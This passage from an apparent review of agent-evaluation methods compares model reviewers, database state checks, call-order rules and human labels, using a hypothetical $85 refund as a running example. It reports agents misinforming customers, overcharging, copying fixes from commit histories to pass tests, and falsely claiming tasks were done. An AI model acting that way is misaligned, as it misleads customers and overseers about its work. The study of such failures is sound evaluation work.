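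The $100 refund would score 1 on all four measures, and so would the refund on another customer's order, because the program compares only argument names, not their values. The reviewers' instructions also forbid them to judge values. That is reasonable for plans written before any tool has run, because the model cannot yet know that the authorised amount is $85. But AgentJudgeBench therefore provides no evidence about wrong values, which are probably the costliest errors in a refund.

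Alignment was lower on hard requests than on easy ones for every combination of plan-writing model and reviewer. Verma and colleagues report that alignment on hard requests without a reference converged to 77–82% for all six reviewers. They describe this as a ceiling that more capable models do not overcome.

The reference trace raised alignment for QwQ-32B and the larger GPT-OSS, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the reference, GPT-5.4 did worse on easy and medium requests, but on hard requests it did better when reviewing plans from four of the five plan-writing models. Gemini's drop came mostly from the order measure, where its alignment was 80% without the reference and 64% with it.

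Verma and colleagues think these reviewers rely too heavily on the reference. They tested this by giving Gemini a reference trace from a different workflow. Its alignment was the same as with the correct reference on medium and hard requests, and 1.8 points higher on easy ones. This shows that Gemini made little use of the reference's content. It doesn't quite show over-reliance, since the result would be the same if including any reference in the prompt changed how the reviewer grades. The paper reports two different figures for Gemini with the correct reference on the same hard plans, 78.9% in this test and 82.2% in the main results.

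### What the 77–82% band means

The band is narrower than the full range of results. Alignment on hard requests without a reference ranged from 69% for plans by SmolLM3 to almost 85% for plans by Llama-3.3-70B. All six reviewers fell inside the band only for plans by Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4. On any one model's plans, though, the reviewers were less than five points apart.

Comparison with a reviewer that always answers 1 helps explain the resemblance. For this baseline, μ = 1 − |p − 1| = p, so its alignment equals the average score of the plans, and its catch rate is zero. The table compares it with the average of the six real reviewers on hard requests without a reference. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Verma and colleagues changed the default score in the prompt from 1 to 0.5.

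| Model that wrote the plans | Always answering 1 | Six reviewers, default 1 | Six reviewers, default 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

Different ways of averaging across workflow shapes can change these figures by up to 1.5 points, so small differences mean little. On plans by Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, the reviewers did no better, within that margin, than always answering "1". Across all five models, they averaged 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for the constant answer. Verma and colleagues say that a reviewer whose scores are independent of the program's would reach 50%, but that baseline makes an alignment near 80% look much more impressive than it is.

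Without a reference, reviewers scored 11.9 points lower on hard requests than on easy ones. With a reference, they scored 8.0 points lower. The baseline that always gives the same answer dropped 13.5 points, because the plans score worse on hard requests. The decline without a reference is therefore weak evidence that reviewers get worse at judging harder requests.

The prompt required scores to default to 1 unless there was a clear structural violation, which encouraged the reviewers to give the same score every time. Pairs of reviewers gave identical scores 79% of the time when they had a reference and 93% of the time when they didn't. Verma and colleagues attribute the increase to the prompt.

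They still conclude that task difficulty is the main cause of the ceiling for capable plan-writing models, because changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by at most one point on plans by Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, which they count as the strongest models. This is fair evidence that the default is not the only cause. On plans by Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3, however, changing that one instruction added 4.1 and 5.6 points, more than the gap between the best and worst reviewer on the same plans.

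Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the reference plans. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a purchase looks unusual. The reference plan checks the timing, then the amount, and then combines the results. The plan under review checks the amount before the timing, which makes no difference because neither check depends on the other. The program gives it 0.33 for order because only the last call is in the expected position. QwQ-32B, which was instructed to judge whether the order is logical, gives it 1, and its alignment on that plan drops to 83%.

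Vaguer requests create a similar problem. If the A17 customer writes only "this isn't right for me, can you sort it out?", an exchange might be as reasonable as a refund, but only the refund matches the key. Verma and colleagues asked three models whether 198 of the hard requests still called for the same tools as the easy versions. All three agreed that they did for 77% of the sample. Without GPT-5.4, the strictest of the three, agreement rose to 97.5%, so the estimate of how often the key is too narrow depends on which models' judgments one accepts.

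A human check of the scoring program counts against these objections. Annotators reviewed 480 scores on 120 hard plans and agreed with 92.7% of them overall and with 97.5% of the order scores. Most of the sampled plans had at least one score below 1, so valid reorderings may be less common than the example suggests. But each plan had only one annotator, who saw the program's scores before judging them, which probably raised agreement. Agreement was lowest for argument structure, at 82.5%, mainly because the program penalises extra arguments that the schema allows.

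The comparison with the constant answer holds however accurate the key is, so the human check does not affect it. Verma and colleagues also recalculated each reviewer's alignment after correcting the scores that the annotators rejected, and found GPT-OSS-120B closest to human judgement. That ranking is hard to trust because the paper reports a drop of 10.2 points for Gemini, although correcting the 35 rejected scores out of 480 could shift an average by at most 7.3 points.

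Other settings had small or inconsistent effects. Turning step-by-step reasoning on or off in QwQ-32B never changed its alignment by more than 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved alignment by at most 0.6 points. If reviewers mostly give the default score, neither setting can change much.

A structured prompt with a rubric for each measure did better than a free-form prompt by 4.8 to 6.5 points when Qwen3-32B reviewed plans by Llama-3.3-70B. When QwQ-32B reviewed plans by SmolLM3, the structured prompt did better by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but worse by 0.8 on hard ones. The free-form prompt also lacked the instruction to default to 1. That instruction alone raises alignment on good plans and can lower it on poor ones, so it might explain this pattern even if the rubric had no benefit.

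### Where a value came from

A grounding check tests whether each value in a call has a source in the request or in an earlier result. A program can do part of this by searching those sources for the text of the value. It will find "A17" in the customer's message, but it may not recognise "next Friday" in a request as the source of a date in a call.

Model reviewers can handle such conversions in principle, but they have a related weakness. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted correct argument values by how the agent could have obtained them. Some values appeared in the text given to the reviewer. Others came from history missing from that text, from a change of format, or from a default in the tool's schema, and some matched no text.

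Ma and colleagues tested seven reviewers with up to 27 billion parameters. Two of them return only a probability, and the other five ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Ma and colleagues set each reviewer's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall, then compared acceptance rates across the different origins.

On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark with long tool results, the reviewers accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source was missing from their input. The input kept only the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each result, as deployed systems often do to save space. In one case, an agent correctly copied a vehicle's identifier from character 2,946 of a list of rental cars, and all four reviewers in the example rejected it.

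Missing text does not explain the whole effect. FC-RewardBench, which *ToolRM* (2025) introduced, pairs correct tool calls with incorrect ones for single requests. The reviewer's input there is complete, and the schema states each default value. Ma and colleagues still found that the reviewers accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the request. The defaults in this test did not warrant more suspicion, since 77% of them were correct, compared with 75% of values from the request.

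Ma and colleagues then ran a controlled test on 257 requests. They moved one value out of each request and into an earlier tool result that listed eight entries, seven of them wrong. The request still identified the correct entry by another attribute. In one version the reviewer could see the correct entry, and in the other that entry came after the point where the tool result was cut off. A wrong entry was visible in both versions.

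AUROC here is the probability that a reviewer scores a correct value higher than a wrong one. For four reviewers, it was between 0.92 and 1.00 when the correct entry was in view, but fell to between 0.40 and 0.49 when the entry was out of view. With the entry still out of view, and counting only comparisons with the visible wrong value, AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.40, so the reviewers usually scored that wrong value higher than the correct one.

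For order A17, if a reviewer's input includes the $100 order total but not the result of the eligibility check, the reviewer might well approve a $100 refund and reject the correct $85. In that case, a shortened record is worse than one the reviewer recognises as incomplete.

Giving three of the four reviewers the full history raised their AUROC to at least 0.98. Ma and colleagues achieved about the same AUROC with all four by adding a written reference to each reviewer's usual input. To produce the reference, a separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed value, then wrote down what the value should be and where it came from.

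The separation between the two models matters. When Ma and colleagues instead added passages from the history that contained the proposed value, reviewers accepted wrong values more often. Three of the four reviewers each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 2. A mistake in the written reference would presumably mislead most reviewers in the same way.

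### Whether the value is right

A value with a source can still be wrong, like the $100 order total. Gurram measured how one such error affects the rest of a run. After the agent wrote its first tool call, a program replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as another city or another patient's identifier. The agent received the result of the altered call and continued.

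Gurram compared 1,085 of these runs with unaltered runs by the same model on the same task. A program that checked the calls, arguments, changes and reported values found errors in 74.5% of the altered runs and 52.4% of the unaltered runs, a difference of 22 points. A panel of three model reviewers put the difference at only 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The reviewers had little chance of doing better, because they read only the agent's final answer and a stored description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", neither of which would show that the agent had asked about another city. The comparison also favours the program somewhat, because a run counts as wrong whenever the agent fails to repeat the call with the correct argument. The result therefore reflects what the reviewers saw and doesn't measure how well a reviewer with the full trajectory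 would have done.

A program's verdicts also depend on its answer key. Gurram audited the benchmark's stored reference traces and found that 360 of the 945 tasks a program could verify had a trace that contradicted the request. Some traces specified the wrong product or the wrong number of days for a forecast. A reviewer or program that relied on the stored traces would have rejected many correct calls, so Gurram's program derived the correct calls from the request.

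*BabelJudge* (KC, June 2026) proposes a more direct test of whether reviewers notice wrong arguments. It defines nine ways to damage a correct trajectory. One changes an argument by reversing a piece of text or shifting a number, and another inserts a call to a nonexistent tool. The reviewer sees the damaged trajectory next to the original and should prefer the original. The framework defines separate scores for wrong or missing arguments and for nonexistent tools.

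KC reports no results for trajectories. Its published measurements come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, comparing pairs of ordinary text answers in four languages. In English, the model chose the better answer about 82% of the time, but it gave the same verdict for only 63% of the pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped.

Even good results on KC's trajectory test would not carry over directly to approving a refund, because a reviewer comparing two trajectories is shown the correct value, which a reviewer of a single proposed refund doesn't have. A schema check finds invented tools, so a model reviewer is hardly needed to catch them.

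Test pairs can also be too easy. A different paper also called *ToolRM* (2025) reports that capable reviewers had little trouble with the wrong calls in FC-RewardBench. It presents a harder test built from multi-turn tasks and wrong calls made by seven stronger models.

### Preconditions and the order of steps

A reviewer that sees the whole trajectory can check whether the agent called the eligibility tool before the refund tool, and whether the eligibility result permitted a refund. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a reviewer from Claude Sonnet 4 to judge tool calls this way. Its instructions cover whether the arguments make sense, the tool's preconditions hold, and the agent interprets the result correctly.

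The reviewer was tested on 59 runs by research agents, in which experts had marked 281 errors. It caught 124 of the 128 errors that involved tool calls, a recall of 97%. It also flagged 17 of the other 153 errors, so 88% of the errors it flagged involved tool calls (its precision).

These figures don't measure false alarms on correct calls, because the count includes only errors that the experts had marked. A reviewer that flagged every call in every run would have scored 100% recall and at least 46% precision by this method. The reviewer was also much better at noticing an error than at locating it in the record, and it cited the right step for only 52 of the 128 tool-call errors.

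*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids that gap by including correct steps as well as faulty ones. It contains 1,000 trajectories from question-answering, research and tool-use tasks, including customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Human annotators labelled each of the 8,509 agent steps as correct and useful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong or harmful (−1). One of the paper's examples is an agent that accepts a customer's claim without using a tool to verify it.

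Every step that depends on an earlier mistake also receives −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the A17 run without the eligibility check, the refund would count as wrong even though the amount is right. Because one mistake can affect many labels, Fan and colleagues also measure how often a reviewer identifies the first wrong step.

Of 20 models tested as reviewers, the best was Gemini 3 Flash with step-by-step reasoning. It gave 81.6% of steps the same label as the annotators, but located the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. On the τ²-bench tasks, which most resemble a refund desk, its figures were 83.4% and 63.6%. First errors tended to come later in those conversations, often as violations of company policy.

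For comparison, two annotators working independently agreed on 89.1% of steps. Both could see official solutions and labels from three models, which may have raised their agreement. A separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84% of steps, so any influence from the models' labels was probably modest.

The two reviewers whose errors Fan and colleagues examined in detail tended to label too many steps correct, and they had particular trouble with neutral steps. As with AgentJudgeBench, a useful baseline is a program that always gives the same answer. About three quarters of the steps in the tasks from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, are correct, so a program that labelled every step correct would have beaten 17 of the 20 models on step accuracy there without finding any errors. On τ²-bench's customer-service tasks,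 the same program would have reached only about 66%, well below the best reviewers, so their labels there do contain information about which steps were wrong.

A reviewer can label a refund step correctly even if the refund never took place. The payment can fail after the tool returns "ok", and that failure appears only in the payment records.

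## What a check of the final state establishes

A program can read those payment records directly. A state check is a program that compares what the agent left behind with what the task required. For order A17 it takes four steps:

1. Load a fixed starting database, in which A17 cost $100 and has no refund.
2. Let the agent deal with the customer.
3. Read the database when the conversation ends.
4. Compare it with the required state: $85 refunded on A17 and every other record unchanged.

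If the payment failed after the tool returned "ok", the program finds no refund and marks the run as failed. It doesn't check which steps the agent took, so an agent that looks up the order twice or reads the policy first can still pass.

### How τ-bench compares databases

The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Its retail database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and its tools are Python functions that change those records in the same way every time. In each task, a language model plays a customer, following written instructions. The people who wrote the task also listed the database changes a correct agent would make, and applying these to the starting database gives the required state.

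In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The only correct change is the return of the bottle to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the required one, and r_output is 1 if the messages contain every required piece of text. Otherwise they are 0.

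A check of the final state only works if each task has exactly one right outcome. If the instructions didn't say which card the customer prefers, for example, two correct runs could leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and examined every task that the agent rarely or never completed.

The comparison depends on the environment. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the AppWorld benchmark runs small tests on the data in its nine simulated apps to see whether the agent completed the task and whether it changed anything it shouldn't have. If an agent's job is to edit a file, a program can compare the file with the expected version.

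That doesn't work for software, because a bug can usually be fixed in many ways. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, runs tests on the repaired code instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass after the fix, and the other passes on the original code and should still pass. The agent's fix has to pass both sets, which the agent can't see.

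### The four faulty refunds

Suppose the refund desk used τ-bench's method for order A17, with "85" as the required text.

| Run | Final database | "85" in the reply? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 refund without the eligibility check | Matches | Yes | Pass |
| $100 refund, while the reply says $85 | Differs: $15 too much on A17 | Yes | Fail |
| Correct refund, with an invented promise in the reply | Matches | Yes | Pass |
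| $85 refund on another customer's order | Differs on two orders | Yes | Fail |

The program would always catch the two runs that sent money to the wrong place or in the wrong amount, because any difference between the two databases fails the run. It would always miss the other two, because the orders table doesn't show that the agent skipped the eligibility check, and the search for "85" doesn't pick up a promise about a courier.

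The result also depends on how much of the database the program reads. If it read only the record for A17, it would catch the refund on the wrong order, because A17 would have no refund. But it would pass an agent that refunded A17 correctly and also refunded a stranger's order. For this reason, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the parts of the state that the task should not change.

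A state check's verdict is reliable only if the required state is known, everything important appears in the records the check reads, and the checking program is correct. Benchmark audits have found cases where each of these conditions fails, and some fail often. These errors also affect research on reviewers, which frequently uses state checks as the standard of correctness.

### When the required state is wrong

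Someone has to work out the right outcome of each task, and mistakes are common. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) contains 580 customer-service tasks with emotional customers. Its developers validated the reference traces by replaying them and also reviewed every task by hand. The manual review found 101 tasks (17%) that needed correcting. A replay can show that the calls run without errors, but not that the customer was entitled to the result.

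τ-bench has had similar trouble. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that audits found required outcomes that contradict the written policy the agent receives. On those tasks, an agent that follows the policy fails.

Sometimes a policy is too ambiguous to determine a single correct outcome. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven airline tasks with this problem. A later release, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. But two of the revised tasks depend on the same clause, and the answer key allows a workaround in one and forbids it in the other. The release settled each case by changing the simulated customer's instructions and left the clause as it was, so a company with that policy would still not know which outcome to require.

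An answer key can also omit a legitimate outcome. Cao and colleagues describe a customer who asks to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency. The agent correctly refuses to cancel or change it, then offers a new booking for $186, which the policy allows. The customer accepts, but the simulator ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never makes the booking and the run passes. If the agent had made the booking, the database would have differed from the key and the run would have failed. Cao and colleagues found only a few such cases.

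The text that a check requires in the agent's reply can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines a τ²-bench run in which a customer asks the agent to cancel two reservations and say what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent cancels the right reservations and correctly answers $708, but the required text is "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. The run failed even though the database matched and every expected call was correct.

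### What the database does not record

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In many tasks the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is identical to the starting one. An agent that explains the rule and refuses leaves the same records as one that never answers.

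That figure is a more useful baseline than zero, because a score of 40% may reflect very little ability. On the 50 airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. The last two scored lower than an agent that does nothing, presumably in part because an agent that tries to help can change the wrong record.

The "corrupt successes" that Cao and colleagues found are more worrying. In these runs, the agent did the job but broke a rule or misinformed the customer. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human representative with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run passed because the task required only that the agent look up the customer and leave the database unchanged.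 A representative who trusted the summary might well have paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m., when the tool result showed 11 p.m. Mistral-Large-3 charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69, and still passed. Violations like these can change which model looks better. In the retail domain, Mistral succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi in 61%. If only successes without a flagged violation are counted, Mistral's rate falls to 16% and Kimi's to 27%.

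GPT-5, acting as the reviewer, flagged 131 airline cases, and Cao and colleagues confirmed 124 of them. Removing the other seven would lower the share of airline successes with violations from 27% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 79% to 75% for Mistral, so false alarms explain little of the result. They did not measure how many violations the reviewer missed, so the true shares could be higher.

The violations also vary in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs (83%) that had a perfect τ²-bench score. The most common violation across the Claude runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message (449 of 723 instances). The benchmark's instructions forbid this, but it seems unlikely to harm anyone. A high violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules the agents broke.

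### When the tests are at fault

Software tests reject some good fixes and accept some bad ones. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened for quality. These were tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

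The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that only a particular implementation could pass. In a task from the pylint project, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features missing from the description.

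OpenAI audited tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not describe the whole benchmark. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and some of the unaudited tasks may also be flawed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer study. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27% of the public tasks). Software engineers, reviewing separately, judged 249 broken (34%). An independent audit described in a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

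Other SWE-Bench Pro tests were too lenient, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. These errors are more dangerous for anyone who wants to certify an action, because the check approves incorrect work.

The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27–34% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8–14% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses about unstated requirements, and others may be incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied fixes from the projects' commit histories instead of solving the tasks. A test of the final code can't detect this copying, because a copied fix may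 work perfectly.

Other benchmarks share SWE-bench's problem. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judged outcomes. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input. It also left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them, so the check did not start from a clean state, as the first step of the procedure requires.

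Comparing two refund records is much simpler than testing a program, so these error rates probably don't apply to a refund desk. The errors in τ-bench's answer keys are a better guide to what could go wrong there.

### Rules about the order of calls

A program can catch the missing eligibility check if it reads the list of calls as well as the final database. *AgentLTL* provides a language for writing such rules. It treats a run as a sequence of calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. A rule is a formula that is either true or false of the sequence. Some of the building blocks are:

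- Called(t): the agent calls tool t at least once.
- CalledWith(t, a): at least one call to t includes the arguments a.
- Before(t₁, t₂): the first call to t₁ comes before the first call to t₂. This is false if the agent never calls one of them.
- InOrder(t₁, …, tₖ): the agent calls these tools in this order, possibly with other calls in between.

Developers can combine these with "and", "or", "not" and operators about time. For instance, a rule can require that a citation eventually follows every search.

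Before(eligibility, refund) is false for the A17 run without the eligibility check, as it should be. But it is also false when the agent correctly transfers an ineligible customer to a human and pays no refund. The desk needs a slightly longer rule:

¬Called(refund) ∨ Before(eligibility, refund)

The rule is satisfied if the agent issues no refund, or if its first eligibility check comes before its first refund. But if the agent handles two orders in one conversation, a check on the first order would satisfy the rule for both, even if the agent never checked the second.

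*AgentLTL* can also combine several rules into a compliance score, which is one minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. It uses six kinds of rule, each with its own weight. The table shows the result of applying one rule of each kind to A17, with a cross for each violation.

| Rule for A17 | Weight | No eligibility check | $100 refund | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the refund tool and not the transfer tool | 2 | | | |
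| The refund names order A17, as in the request | 1.5 | | | ✗ |
| All five tool calls occur in the right order | 4 | ✗ | | |
| The eligibility check comes before the refund | 3 | ✗ | | |
| There is exactly one eligibility check | 3 | ✗ | | |
| The refund's arguments are exactly A17 and $85 | 1 | | ✗ | ✗ |
| **Compliance score** | | **0.31** | **0.93** | **0.83** |

The run that cost nobody any money gets by far the lowest score, and the overpayment gets almost full marks. This makes sense because *AgentLTL* also uses the score as a training reward, and gives exact arguments a low weight so that one arithmetic slip doesn't cancel the credit for an otherwise correct procedure. A desk that approves payments should instead require every rule to hold, or at least the rules that protect money.

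The run with the invented promise violates none of the six rules and scores 1.00. *AgentLTL* has another rule that requires every identifier, file path and number in the final answer to appear in a tool result. A promise that a courier will come tomorrow morning contains none of these, so it passes that rule too. A refusal without them also passes, much as the silent airline agent passes the database comparison.

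*AgentLTL*'s experiments confirm, without relying on a model reviewer, that an agent's outcome can be good when its procedure is poor, and vice versa. The experiments tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure with artificial arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but satisfied only 15% of the rules about the overall sequence. Qwen3-Next-80B gave the right answer in only 43% of runs, although its average compliance score was 0.87.

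However, some of those violations may be harmless, because the rules came from a single reference trace for each task. Mohammadi's exact-sequence rule had the same weakness. In a working business, experts would have to write the rules by hand, and *AgentLTL* does not measure how often they would make mistakes.

### When a model infers the state

State checks also need an environment that a program can reset and read, which can take a lot of work to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. In the paper's alternative, developed at PayPal, language models simulate the customer and the tools, and another model replaces the database by tracking what it would contain.

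Each test scenario specifies the customer's goal, the initial facts and the expected final state. After every tool call, the tracking model reads the whole history and writes out the current state. It may record a change only if the tool's result indicates success. If the customer asks to add $100 to a balance of $450 and the simulated tool confirms it, the tracking model should write $550. A final model checks the last inferred state and the agent's messages against the scenario. Chuang and colleagues call this proxy state-based evaluation.

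Three people judged 50 of the tracker's state updates and, by majority vote, rated 92% correct. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. Because the tracker rereads the full history each time, an early error need not persist.

The final verdicts are less certain. Chuang and colleagues say that people and the model judge agree more than 90% of the time, but that appears to be an average over three questions. The reported agreement among two experts and the judge was 82.7% on whether the agent achieved the customer's goal, and 94.7% on whether the simulated customer or tools had made something up, which rarely happened. The paper describes these figures as the share of 50 conversations on which all three raters agreed, but neither percentage is possible with 50 conversations. Both are possible if they are the share of the 150 pairs of labels that matched,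 in which case all three raters agreed about the goal in only 74% of conversations.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-5's success rate fell from 86% to 76%, and the other four agents' rates fell by 5 to 12 points, but the ranking of the five agents stayed the same. The method therefore seems better for comparing agents than for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

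Chuang and colleagues' tracker also cannot replace a check of real records, because it works from the conversation and the tool results. That is reasonable in a simulation, where there is no bank behind the refund tool and nothing to check beyond the tool's result. In real use, a tracker that read "ok" would record an $85 refund even if the payment had failed.

### Live systems

A company checking live refunds has the real records, but usually nobody has written down in advance that the owner of A17 should get $85. If the policy is precise, a program can calculate the amount from the order and the fee. If the policy is ambiguous, like the airline clause with two opposite answers, someone has to decide what it means first. The company can still enforce general limits, such as never refunding more than the authorised amount. That limit would catch the $100 refund, but not an agent that wrongly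 refused to pay anything.

The agent may not have made every change to the database. In the original τ-bench, only the agent can alter it, but *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that τ²-bench's telecom tasks also let the simulated customer make changes. In a real shop, employees, other customers and automatic processes may write to the same database while the agent is working. A refund on another customer's order might be the agent's mistake or an employee's legitimate work. To tell which, a program, or a reviewer with access to the database, needs a log of who made each change.

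The result can also depend on when the check runs. A refund may still be pending when the conversation ends, so a check at that moment could fail a correct refund or pass one that the bank later rejects.

A benchmark can reload its database after a bad run, but a company can't unsend a message and may not recover money it paid to the wrong customer. Stopping the agent earlier is also risky. *AgentLTL* points out that an interrupted process can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's old booking and a rule then blocks the new one, the customer has no flight.

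## How reviewers' verdicts compare with state checks and human labels

Programs and reviewers both make mistakes, so several studies have had people judge the same runs to determine which is right when the two disagree. Which method is more accurate depends on what the reviewer sees and how easily a program can check the task.

### Web tasks judged three ways

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) made the main early comparison, in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks of web tasks, such as shopping, posting on forums and updating business software. Six experts read the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning, then labelled each run a success or a failure. A second expert relabelled one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

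The study tested 12 reviewers and the benchmarks' own checking programs against these labels. Most reviewers received the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the final page, either as a screenshot or as a text outline. None reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each reviewer passed had failed. The checking programs had a precision of 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

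For WebArena, a benchmark that hosts its own copies of six kinds of website, the published percentages are precise enough to calculate the number of runs behind them. The experts judged 119 of 310 runs successful.

| | GPT-4o reviewer | WebArena's program |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed (of 191) | 45 | 17 |
| Successful runs rejected (of 119) | 13 | 55 |
| Catch rate | 76% | 91% |
| False-alarm rate | 11% | 46% |
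| Catch rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Share of passed runs that had failed | 30% | 21% |
| Agreement with the experts | 81% | 77% |

Judged against the experts' labels, the reviewer was too lenient and the program was too strict. The reviewer's verdicts matched those labels slightly more often, so it gives the better estimate of how many runs succeeded. Someone who approves payments might still prefer the program because it passed far fewer failed runs.

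Much of the program's strictness comes from matching text. One user asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine, and the agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence. The program failed the run because it required the reply to be exactly "Acadia National Park". According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), WebArena originally checked some tasks by the agent's reply, some by the final web address and some by the state of the website. The 46% false-alarm rate therefore doesn't apply to a program that only compares refund records.

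The reviewer's errors often came from the agent's own account of the run. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the reviewer repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the shopping cart, but the reviewer described a completed purchase.

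The reviewer and the program also both ranked two of the agents in the wrong order. On WebArena, the experts put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 42% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's at 33%. The reviewer's figures were 50% and 53%, and the program's were 26% and 29%. A constant error rate would shrink the gap between two agents but could not reverse it, so each method's error rate must have differed between the two agents.

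The reviewers were much worse at spotting side effects, meaning unnecessary actions with consequences the user didn't want. Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with four different views of the final page. With the most accurate view, 7.2% of its side-effect flags were correct.

### Better reviewers and better programs

Reviewers of web tasks have improved since then. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe Microsoft's "Universal Verifier", which splits the judgment into stages:

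1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run.
2. It selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, from anywhere in the run.
3. It scores the criteria with and without the screenshots, to expose claims that the screenshots don't support.
4. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

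This reviewer passed between 1% and 8% of the runs that people had labelled as failures. Among older reviewers, WebVoyager's passed at least 45% and WebJudge passed at least 22%. According to Rosset and colleagues, the new reviewer agreed with people as often as people agreed with one another.

The comparison does not separate the effects of model, input and design. The Universal Verifier used GPT-5.2, while WebVoyager's reviewer used GPT-4o and WebJudge used o4-mini. The older reviewers also received less information, since WebVoyager's lacked the list of actions and WebJudge lacked the agent's final answer. The Universal Verifier team credits its design for the better results, and estimates that better criteria alone produced about half of the improvement in kappa during development. But an expert refined that design over 32 experiments, scoring each version against human labels, so it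 may do somewhat worse on new kinds of runs. WebVoyager's reviewer had also done well when its developers first tested it, showing 85.3% agreement with people on 300 tasks and a kappa of 0.70.

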